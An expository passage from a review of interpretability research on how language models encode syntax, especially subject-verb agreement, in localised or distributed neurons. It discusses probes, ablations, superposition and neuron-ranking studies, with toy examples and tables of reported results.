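# Distributed and localised encoding of syntax in the neurons of language models

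## Neurons, tests of syntax, and what "distributed" means

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Training on large amounts of ordinary text is enough for such a model to follow most of a language's grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb. Agreement between a verb and its subject is part of syntax, the part of grammar that governs how words combine into sentences. To get the agreement right, the network must encode that the subject is plural. Researchers have looked for this information in the network's neurons, the individual values that make up its internal activity, and have asked whether it is in a handful of neurons or spread over thousands.

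To compute its probabilities, the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For the sentence about the keys, only the logits for "are" and "is" matter. The logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equals the logarithm of P(are)/P(is), so it is positive exactly when "are" is more likely. Many experiments use this difference to measure how strongly a model's probabilities favour the correct verb form.

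### Three kinds of neuron

The word "neuron" refers to several different objects in this literature. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for a single dimension of the output of any network component. Another survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), restricts it to one intermediate dimension of a transformer's feed-forward block. Three kinds of neuron appear often.

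The oldest is the LSTM cell. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a fixed set of memory cells at each word: new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × candidate value. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Despite the name, a forget gate of 1 keeps all the old content. A third gate, the output gate, controls how much of the content reaches the rest of the network. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) explains how one cell could use these gates to handle agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the input gate opens at "keys" and the cell stores a value that stands for plural. During "to the cabinet", the input gate stays shut and the forget gate stays at 1, so "cabinet" cannot overwrite the stored value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the value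 raises the score of "are".

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, have no such cells. They keep a separate vector for every token. In the standard description, given by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP, and adds the outputs of both to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Only attention moves information from one token to another. The model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", the last token, so to get the verb's number right it needs attention to bring information from the plural noun three tokens earlier.

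The second kind of neuron is in the MLP. The block expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down to the width of the residual stream. An MLP activation is one entry of the longer vector after the nonlinearity and before the projection. A given MLP neuron might take a high value at "keys" and a low one at "key". This value scales a fixed vector, which the block adds to the residual stream. The same neuron has a separate value at each token ("The", "keys", "to" and so on), so Arora and colleagues count it as a different node at each position.

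The third kind is a coordinate of a layer's output, which is one entry in the residual stream, such as the 412th value of the vector at "cabinet" after the tenth layer. BERT base, a transformer from 2018, has 768 such coordinates per layer. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) search coordinates of this kind in seven models. The smallest, GPT2-XL, has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, or 76,800 in all. Each coordinate sums contributions from everything earlier in the network. No nonlinearity acts on it separately, so the architecture gives less reason to expect a single coordinate to stand for anything in particular than it does for a single MLP activation (MLP activations form what researchers call a privileged basis). Two studies can therefore both report on "the neurons that encode number" when there is better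 reason to treat one study's neurons as natural units than the other's.

### The agreement test

The standard test goes back to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). They took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs, cut each one off before the verb, and trained an LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They also tested a language model, which had no such training, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of the original verb. The model passes on "The keys to the cabinet" if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

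The noun "cabinet" makes the example hard. Linzen and colleagues call a noun an attractor if it stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. A rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, but it does well on ordinary text because most sentences are short and most verbs are close to their subjects. A network that received only the nouns of each sentence still predicted the verb correctly about 95% of the time, so high average accuracy is weak evidence of syntax. The network that received every word made errors on 0.83% of sentences overall, but on about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The language models of 2016 did far worse on these cases. One that was very large for its day erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Later LSTMs closed much of the gap. The one that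 Lakretz and colleagues analysed, with 1,300 hidden units, scored 93.9% on a version of the same Wikipedia test.

A related design uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one detail that makes one grammatical and the other not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, the benchmark that Kryvosheieva and colleagues use, contains 1,000 pairs for each of 67 English phenomena, from agreement to ellipsis. Experiments that alter a model's internals often need different pairs, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". Neither is ungrammatical, but their subjects differ in number and so require different verb forms. The kind of pair a study uses matters because a neuron that reacts to a grammatical error does not necessarily distinguish plural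 from singular.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues remark that earlier searches for syntactic neurons have mostly studied agreement. This is largely because agreement is convenient to test. The answer is binary and depends on a single word. Linzen and colleagues could generate almost unlimited examples from raw text without identifying the subject, because the verb in the original sentence supplies the answer. Agreement has also long interested linguists for theoretical reasons. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so a rule limited to a fixed window of words cannot capture the dependency. The verb must agree with the noun that heads the subject, wherever that noun appears in the sentence. But the focus on agreement leaves the evidence narrow. Pronouns, word order and the placement of words like "any" follow other rules, and a finding about agreement may not carry over to them.

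### Number and structure

Grammatical number is a property of words, and in English it is either singular or plural. "Keys" is plural in nearly any sentence, and a model can store that fact with the word. In Linzen and colleagues' LSTM, the direction along which the noun vectors varied most corresponded almost perfectly to singular versus plural, before the network had processed any sentence. Which noun governs the verb, however, depends on the structure of the sentence. "The toys of the boy" takes a plural verb, but after "The toys that the boy", the next verb is singular because "boy" is the subject of its own clause.

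To pass the agreement test, a model must identify the subject and its number, but the test gives only one result for both. Some of the errors that Linzen and colleagues examined came from misidentifying the subject, and others from misjudging the number of a correctly identified subject, as in "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", where the writer treats the paragraphs as one quantity. An LSTM could divide these tasks by storing number in one cell and using other cells to control that cell's gates.

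*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) proposes an analogous split inside transformer attention. An attention block scores how well a "query" vector at one token matches a "key" vector at another, and copies a third vector, the "value", in proportion to the match. Under the paper's hypothesis, the match picks out the subject, and the value carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A neuron that distinguishes the noun "keys" from the noun "key" would then be part of the content being copied. The encoding of number could be entirely localised while the mechanism that finds the subject is spread over many components, or the other way round. Evidence about where a model encodes number therefore concerns only one fairly simple part of syntax.

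### Localised, sparse and distributed codes

The terms for how information is spread across neurons come from neuroscience. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, order neural codes by the fraction of neurons active for a given item. A local code is like a computer keyboard, with one key per character. It is easy to read, but N neurons that can be on or off represent at most N items. A dense distributed code represents each item as a pattern over all the neurons. This allows up to 2^N patterns, but each is hard to decode because the whole population has to be taken into account. Sparse codes lie between the two. Lakretz and colleagues applied this scheme to language models by asking what fraction of a network's units carries grammatical number. In this sense, information is localised if one or a few units carry it, sparse if a small fraction do, and distributed if a large fraction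 do.

No agreed threshold separates the three. One per cent of GPT2-XL's residual coordinates is a small fraction, and it comes to 768 units.

The extreme case of localised encoding is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the phrase to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in the late 1960s, about a surgeon who cures a patient of his mother by removing all of the about 18,000 cells that respond to her. Even the extreme case therefore allowed for many copies, and Gross points out that with such redundancy, losing a cell or two might not affect perception. Lakretz and colleagues borrowed the term for two LSTM cells that store grammatical number over long distances.

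The tale also shows that "local" is ambiguous. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* explains that many neuroscientists call a code local if each neuron responds to only one thing, however many neurons respond to that thing. The 18,000 mother cells are local by this standard. Studies of language models more often count how many neurons carry a given feature, and by that measure the mother cells are distributed. The two measures can also disagree the other way, since a single neuron may carry all the information about grammatical number and also respond to French text and to dates. Number has only two values, so one neuron is enough to encode it. If a network spreads it over many neurons, there must be another reason, for instance that the network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping patterns (superposition).

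### Encoded, used, necessary

Researchers study what neurons encode by training probes on their activations or by changing those activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts a linguistic label, such as "plural". The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the label applies. Researchers can then rank the neurons by the sizes of their weights. To change activations, they run the model on a sentence, overwrite the values of chosen neurons partway through, and let the rest of the computation proceed. An ablation sets each chosen neuron to zero or to its average value. An activation swap sets it to the value it takes on a matched sentence. For example, a few neurons can be given their values from "The key to the cabinet" while the rest of the model processes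 "The keys to the cabinet".

These procedures test different things: whether the neurons encode the information, whether the model uses it, and whether the behaviour fails without them. An invented network with four neurons, A, B, C and D, shows how much their results can differ. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals D × (2B + C), and A has no effect on the output. On the plural sentence all four neurons have the value 1, so the difference is 3 and the network picks "are". On the singular sentence A, B and C have the value −1 and D stays at 1, so the difference is −3. The table shows the difference on the plural sentence after each intervention, with averages taken over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences.

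| Neurons changed | Number readable? | Set to zero | Set to average | Swapped from the singular sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | yes | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | yes | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| D | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A probe would read number from A perfectly, but nothing depends on A. The network uses B, since swapping that one neuron's value flips the answer to "is", but B is not necessary, because the network still prefers "are" without it. Only removing B and C together eliminates that preference. Setting D to zero destroys agreement, even though D has the same value for singular and plural subjects and so carries no information about number. Setting D to its average does no harm, so whether it counts as necessary depends on which replacement value the experimenter chooses.

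Real networks show the same mismatches between what probes can decode and what the model uses. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if, as in A, the model does not. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m, a small transformer, do not affect the verb when altered. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse in image models that count objects, where swapping certain activations in the middle layers changes the answer even though probes recover little about the count from them.

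Necessity is the hardest of the three to interpret. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a component as necessary if removing or zeroing it reliably damages the behaviour, and adds that such damage does not identify what information the component carries. If removing a neuron does no damage, the result is also ambiguous, because the neuron may have contributed nothing or the rest of the network may have compensated for its loss. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to experiments in which later parts of a transformer partly compensated for ablated attention components, by an amount that varied from input to input.

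## Why a network might keep syntax in a few neurons or spread it over many

A language model's training text specifies only which word comes next, and leaves open what each neuron does. Smolensky (1988) made the general point in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that the inner units of a network never receive target values. So if one neuron comes to track whether the subject is plural, something about the architecture or the statistics of language must have favoured that arrangement.

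### The original case for distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued in *Distributed Representations* that a network generalises better when it represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units. When such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of the same units are active for gorillas, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If each animal had its own single unit, the network would need an extra mechanism to carry over what it had learned. Nouns could work the same way. If the patterns for "keys" and "doors" share a part that stands for plural, then what the network learns about verbs after "keys" also applies after "doors".

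Hinton and colleagues' other main argument for distributed codes is efficiency. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. That is 1 bit if the unit is on half the time, but only about 0.01 bits if it is on once in a thousand inputs. Giving every rare item its own unit therefore wastes most of the network's capacity. It is better to let each unit respond to a broad range of items and to identify the item from the combination of active units, a scheme known as coarse coding. But if the items are so common that dedicated units would already be on about half the time, Hinton and colleagues note that coarse coding can only make things worse. Grammatical number is close to that limit. If a third of subjects are plural, a single unit for the number of the current subject conveys 0.92 bits, so the efficiency argument favours a local code here, because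 spreading number over many units would gain almost nothing.

Hinton and colleagues also expected localisation on a coarser scale. They describe their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for different kinds of content and distributed patterns inside each module. A language model could likewise handle agreement entirely within two or three layers and still encode grammatical number across every neuron in them.

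Any such scheme faces the binding problem. If a network has one unit for "plural" and another for "singular", "The keys to the cabinet" turns both on, and nothing records which belongs to the subject. A network could reserve a unit for each combination, such as "plural subject", but the number of combinations grows quickly. Smolensky (1990) proposed a solution that needs no dedicated units. Each role in a structure gets its own pattern, the network multiplies that pattern by the pattern for whatever fills the role, and it adds up the products.

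Suppose two neurons encode the number of a subject and of another noun. Each noun has a pattern, (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the other noun, which is multiplied by +1 if the noun is plural and −1 if it is singular. The neurons' activations are the sum of the two results. "The keys to the cabinet" gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), "The key to the cabinets" gives (0, −2), "The keys to the cabinets" gives (2, 0), and "The key to the cabinet" gives (−2, 0). The two activations add up to +2 whenever the subject is plural and −2 whenever it is singular. Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the subject's number, because each is 0 in half the cases. The code is fully distributed even though it follows an exact, discrete rule about subjects, so a model that obeys a grammatical rule without exception may still have no single neuron for it.

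Arora and colleagues cite Smolensky's chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) for the view that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with individual neurons. The chapter by Hinton and colleagues appeared in the same collection.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the efficiency argument a modern form. It treats each feature as a direction, given by a fixed vector, and the network's activity as the sum of these vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If the directions can overlap slightly, a network can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The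 drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is present, the features that overlap with it also appear to be slightly present.

In the smallest case of sharing, one neuron encodes two features, a and b, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The neuron's value is a − b. If only one feature is present, the next layer can recover both strengths exactly with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, since ReLU(a − b) gives a and ReLU(b − a) gives b. If both are present at full strength, the neuron's value is 0 and the network loses both. Sharing a neuron therefore works well for rare features but not for common ones. Two independent features that each occur in 1% of inputs appear together in one input in 10,000, while two that each occur in half of all inputs appear together in a quarter of them.

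A researcher who records this neuron will see it respond to two unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and neurons that respond to one feature are called monosemantic. To find out when each kind forms, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, penalising errors more heavily on the features they had designated as important. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, like a and b above. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. As a feature's frequency and importance changed, it switched abruptly between being ignored, being stored with overlap and having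 its own dimension.

A further experiment used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. When they were moderately rare, many neurons still represented a single feature, especially if it was among the most important, while others mixed several. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. Such a neuron's highest activations nearly all come from its primary feature, so a researcher who inspects only the sentences that activate it most strongly could mistake a mixed neuron for one that detects only plurals.

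It is unclear what this implies for syntax. The grammatical number of the current subject matters in almost every sentence, so it is a common feature. Its importance is harder to judge, because English marks agreement mainly on present-tense verbs and the model has many other words to predict. Other syntactic features, such as the number of a subject inside a relative clause, are much rarer. On this theory, a single model could give the first feature its own neuron and store the second in superposition. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. They also admit that their working definition of a feature, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, is slightly circular.

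Superposition also complicates the connections between neurons. If two features overlap, a weight that serves one also affects the other. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. A neuron's positive connection to "are" may be only a by-product of something else the neuron does.

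### The same code on different axes

Superposition concerns how many features share a neuron. The number of neurons that a single feature occupies is a separate matter, and it can depend entirely on the choice of axes, even if the network stores no other feature.

Suppose that 100 neurons encode whether a subject is singular or plural. A plural subject shifts their joint activity by +2 along one direction, and a singular subject shifts it by −2. The squares of the 100 shifts must add up to 2², and all the neurons shift equally, so each one shifts by 2/√100 = 0.2. Each neuron also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and plural and singular subjects are equally common. Guessing from the sign of one neuron's activity gives the right answer about 58% of the time. Adding up the activity of all 100 neurons and dividing by 10 gives a signal of ±2, while the noise still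 has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of this sum is right about 98% of the time, and no other weighting of the neurons does better.

Accuracy falls slowly as neurons are removed. With 99 left, the best accuracy is still 97.7%. With 50 it is 92%, and with 10 it is 74%. Each neuron contributes a little independent evidence, so the neurons are not redundant in the stricter sense of being copies of one another.

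If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the number direction, the first coordinate becomes the sum divided by 10. It shifts by ±2 and has noise of standard deviation 1. The other 99 coordinates contain only noise, which is independent of the noise in the first because rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent Gaussian noise of equal size.

| Coordinates available | Accuracy on the original axes | Accuracy on the rotated axes |
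|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| All except the most informative one | 97.7% | 50% |
| Only the most informative one | 57.9% | 97.7% |

The rotation preserves all the information, but grammatical number, which was distributed over the original neurons, is now localised in a single rotated coordinate. Removing that coordinate erases the information about number, whereas removing any one of the original neurons does no harm.

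### Where the axes matter

Whether one description is better than the other depends on what the network does with the activity. If the next step only multiplies it by a matrix of weights, the choice makes no difference, because rotating the activity and applying the opposite rotation to the matrix gives exactly the same results. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis (a basis is a set of axes). Their example is the transformer's residual stream, which the attention and MLP blocks read from and write to through matrices.

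The hidden neurons of an MLP are different because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Take two neurons whose values before the nonlinearity are 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If one first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, the values become about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The rotated network therefore computes a different function. One can still rotate the activations after the nonlinearity and compensate in the next projection, but the rotated coordinates only describe the result of a computation that the model carried out along the original axes.

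A privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with neurons. In the toy networks with a ReLU on each hidden neuron, common features lined up with neurons, while rare ones were mixed across them. Elhage and colleagues consider a privileged basis necessary for asking what a neuron means. Arora and colleagues suggest that a privileged basis is why they needed about 100 times fewer MLP activations than MLP outputs to account for agreement.

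In the residual stream, finding grammatical number in a few coordinates is more informative than finding it spread over many. If the stream's axes are arbitrary, almost any direction will be spread over many coordinates, so a distributed result shows only that the number direction does not lie along an axis. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a direction would almost never be confined to two or three coordinates by chance, so finding number in so few would suggest that the axes are not arbitrary.

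There is independent evidence that the axes of the residual stream are not entirely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, followed up Tim Dettmers's observation that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This should not happen on arbitrary axes, because a large feature would contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates, just as the signal of 2 in the example becomes 0.2 in each of 100 neurons. In their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had extreme values in between 20 and 60 of its 1,280 residual coordinates. They also computed the activity's kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. Arbitrary axes should give a kurtosis of about 3, as in a Gaussian distribution. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same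 activity reduced it to almost exactly 3.

Yet the model did not depend on these particular axes. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each block, is the only step in a standard transformer that treats residual coordinates individually. The researchers replaced it with a version that works the same on any axes and still found the extreme coordinates. When they rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted its weights to match, its prediction error barely changed. Models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks learned as well as the original.

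That left the training procedure as the likely cause. Most transformers learn with Adam, an algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so gives the existing axes a special role. Adam was therefore the provisional explanation, and a later experiment supports it. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling, showed no privileged basis in its residual stream. Residual coordinates in ordinary models are thus partly privileged as a side effect of training. A study that finds syntax in a few of these coordinates could be right, but extreme values in a coordinate are not by themselves a reason to expect syntax there.

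### The case for near-symbolic grammar

Linguistics offers a different reason to expect localised grammar. Boleda's 2026 talk *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, which shares its title with a 2025 paper, starts by observing that language is both regular and messy. English verbs take tense endings and prepositions never do, so there is no word "befored". But "go" becomes "went", and "frightened" lies somewhere between verb and adjective, since a child can seem "very frightened" but an email cannot seem "very sent". Discrete symbols and rules suit the regular side of language, and graded, distributed patterns suit the messy side. Because neural networks are nonlinear, they can in principle use both. Boleda hypothesises that the language data itself pushes models to encode grammar in a more symbol-like way and conceptual meaning in a more distributed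 way.

Some findings fit this well, including one of Boleda's examples, a neuron that Bau and colleagues found in a machine translation model in 2019. Changing the value of this one neuron switched the French translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" from the past tense to the present.

Boleda also acknowledges weaknesses in the case. Researchers typically pick a textbook category, such as agreement, then look for where a model encodes it. They would find some grammatical neurons this way even if symbol-like processing were rare, and they would miss discrete mechanisms that match no textbook category. Macocco, Graichen, Boleda and Baroni found one such mechanism in 2025. They looked for coordinates in the last layer that take extreme values on most inputs, and found between 4 and 38 of them in each of eight models. In many but not all of the models, these coordinates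 raise the probability of frequent words such as "the", which is close to a discrete rule about word frequency.

Unfinished work by Boleda and colleagues measures how much of a model contributes to each prediction. So far it has produced little evidence of widespread near-symbolic processing. If the hypothesis held, grammatical predictions should involve less of the model than predictions about meaning, but the slides from an earlier talk describe the prospects for that result as "not looking great!" When Boleda spoke again in March 2026, the title had become *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language?*

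The hypothesis is also hard to test. It compares grammar with meaning, so finding agreement in ten neurons supports it only if comparable aspects of meaning take more than ten. A code can be symbolic without being localised. The two-neuron code for "The keys to the cabinet" is fully rule-like, but neither neuron alone encodes the subject's number. A distributed code for agreement would therefore count against only the version of Boleda's idea in which single neurons or small groups encode grammar.

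### What to expect from the experiments

If the number direction has no special relation to the neurons, real models should behave like the 100 neurons on their original axes. Accuracy should rise slowly as a classifier uses more neurons, and removing any one of them should make almost no difference. Choosing the best coordinates after a random rotation should work about as well as choosing the best original neurons. The rotation is a useful control, because a small set of neurons that predicts number well is evidence that syntax is localised only if an equally small set of rotated coordinates does worse.

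The theory of superposition predicts a mix of localised and distributed encoding. Common and important features should align with a few MLP neurons, while rarer ones should share neurons with unrelated material. Removing the neurons behind a rare construction should therefore harm other abilities too. Within syntax, the number of neurons that encode a feature should depend on how often the model uses that feature and how much it helps prediction.

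On Boleda's account, whether a phenomenon gets dedicated neurons depends on how regular it is, rather than on its frequency and importance. Agreement is both common and regular, so the two accounts predict much the same thing, and finding a small set of agreement neurons would not show which is right. Their predictions differ for rules that are strict but seldom relevant, such as those that govern where "any" can appear, and for aspects of meaning that are common but vague. The rare rules should get the dedicated neurons if regularity is what matters, and the common aspects of meaning should get them if frequency and importance do.

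## Reading syntax from subsets of neurons

One way to find out how many neurons encode a grammatical property is to train a probe on all of them, discard most of them, and check how well a probe does on the rest. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced the procedure that later studies adopted or criticised. They applied it to LSTMs trained as translation or language models, and counted each coordinate of an LSTM's output at a word as a neuron.

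### From a probe to a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues ran 20,000 sentences through each model, recorded every neuron's value at every word, and paired the values with a label for that word, such as "noun". They then trained a linear classifier, with a separate set of weights for each label. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The first term measures the classifier's errors. The other two penalise large weights, a combination known as elastic-net regularisation. The λ₁ penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. When several neurons carry the same information, it tends to keep only one of them, while the λ₂ penalty tends to spread the weight across them all.

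The method ranks neurons by first sorting them separately for each label by the absolute size of their weights. For each label, it takes the top neurons that together make up a small percentage of the label's total weight, and puts them at the head of a common list. It then raises the percentage step by step and appends the newly qualifying neurons. Researchers keep the top N neurons on the list and measure accuracy, either by setting all the others to zero and reusing the original classifier, or by training a new classifier on the N neurons alone.

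The two measurements can differ greatly. On English part-of-speech tags, the classifier for the translation model scored 93.5% with all neurons, but 15.8% when all except the bottom 10% of the ranking were set to zero. A new classifier trained on only that bottom 10% scored 80.6%, and one trained on the top 10% scored 89.1%. The bottom neurons therefore encoded much information that the original classifier had barely used. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information was spread across the network, though unevenly.

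A neuron can also rank low because of the λ₂ penalty. Suppose ten neurons are exact copies of each other and their weights must sum to 1. Σw² is 1 if one neuron has all the weight, but only 0.1 if all ten share it equally, so the penalty favours equal weights. Each copy then has a weight of 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.3, even though any one copy could replace all ten. Near the bottom of such a ranking, neurons that encode nothing are mixed with neurons that have many near-duplicates.

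Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the top neurons together held 25% of the weight for each label. The count was several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but fewer than ten for the sentence-final full stop and for words like "where". One neuron had high positive values at verbs like "supports" and strongly negative values at past-tense verbs. But tagging parts of speech is a weak test of syntax, because a lookup table that gave each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6%, only about two points below the classifier that used every neuron in the translation model.

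### Minimal sets in BERT

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to transformers, and to tasks that depend more on sentence structure, in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. One task was chunking, which marks where short phrases begin and continue. Another was tagging with combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which a word's tag specifies what it combines with. In "The committee supported the efforts", the tag for "supported" specifies that the verb takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. Assigning these tags correctly comes close to parsing the sentence.

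Durrani and colleagues joined the outputs of BERT base's 12 layers with the word embeddings that feed into the first. These 13 vectors have 768 coordinates each, which gives 9,984 neurons per word. They then added neurons in ranked order, 1% at a time, until a classifier retrained on only those neurons came within half a percentage point of the accuracy reached with all of them.

| BERT, accuracy in % | Part of speech | Chunking | CCG tags |
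|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 neurons | 96.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 |
| Top 20%, rest set to zero | 90.2 | 89.0 | 75.1 |
| Random 20%, rest set to zero | 28.5 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Bottom 20%, rest set to zero | 16.9 | 66.8 | 59.1 |
| Neurons needed after retraining | 400 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The 400 neurons for parts of speech are 4% of the total and cover 45 tags, or about nine neurons per tag if no tags share neurons. CCG tagging needed 15%. Durrani and colleagues infer that syntax is spread over more neurons than simpler properties of words, but CCG tagging may need more neurons because it has hundreds of tags. Chunking is better evidence for their view, because it has about half as many labels as part-of-speech tagging and still needed two and a half times as many neurons.

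These counts depend on how much loss in accuracy is allowed. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two points instead of half a point, the minimal set for CCG shrank by more than half, from 1,500 neurons to 698. The smaller set scored 91.7% on the test sentences, 0.4 points below the full network.

The CCG column also shows the clearest sign of redundancy. A random fifth of the neurons did almost as well as the fifth with the largest weights, so the classifier's evidence for CCG tags must have been spread across the network, as Durrani and colleagues also conclude. This conclusion holds less well for ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, in which the random fifth scored 41% on CCG and the top fifth 68%.

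The low scores in the part-of-speech column are harder to interpret, because these classifiers still used weights meant for all 9,984 neurons. The top 20% of neurons scored 90.2% with those weights, while the 400 neurons with a retrained classifier scored 95.9%. The gap between the top and bottom rows is also partly a product of the method, because Durrani and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ with a formula that rewarded a large difference in accuracy between the top and bottom 20%, as well as high accuracy overall.

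Part of the redundancy comes from counting each coordinate 13 times. All of BERT's layers add to the same residual stream, so the 412th coordinate after one layer tends to resemble the 412th after the next. A random fifth of the 9,984 neurons will include about 726 of the 768 coordinates in at least one layer, which makes it much closer to an approximate copy of the whole network than to a fifth of it. Measuring how widely a property is spread within a layer requires probing that layer alone.

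Durrani and colleagues also noticed that models needing the same number of neurons for a task can differ in how specialised those neurons are. XLNet, a transformer of the same size as BERT, also needed 400 neurons for parts of speech, but each tag had fewer neurons and shared fewer of them with other tags. BERT's top neurons tended to serve many tags at once.

### Phrase structure from almost any subset

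In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to test for constituency, the grouping of words into nested phrases. The probes recovered whole phrase-structure trees from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scoring 82.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct tree. The same probes scored 51.4 on a BERT with random weights.

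For chunking, they trained new classifiers on RoBERTa's top-ranked, bottom-ranked and randomly chosen neurons. The three accuracy curves nearly coincided. Whichever group they used, 20% to 30% of the neurons was enough to match the full network's accuracy of 95.9%. Because they retrained each classifier, this is stronger evidence of redundancy than the CCG scores in the table. But 20% of the network is still about 2,000 neurons from many layers, so the result does not mean that a few dozen arbitrary neurons would be enough.

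The ranking failed altogether on a task about pairs of words. The probe received the two words' vectors joined end to end and had to identify the smallest phrase containing both words. Neurons ranked as important sometimes did worse on this task than randomly chosen ones.

Arps and colleagues worried that a probe might use meaning to guess structure, so they made nonsense versions of their sentences by replacing a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context. When they trained and tested on the more scrambled version, chunking accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 90.2%. But only 20.7% of the top tenth of neurons for normal text were also in the top tenth for the scrambled text. They attribute this to the probe switching from semantic to syntactic neurons. Redundancy would produce much the same result, because if many sets of neurons work equally well,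 a small change in the training data can make the classifier switch from one set to another. The overlap is still about twice the 10% expected by chance, so the two rankings did have something in common.

### Encoding or memorising

A probe can score well even if the model has not encoded any grammar. If the probe can tell words apart, it may simply learn that "the" is a determiner and "keys" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "keys" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

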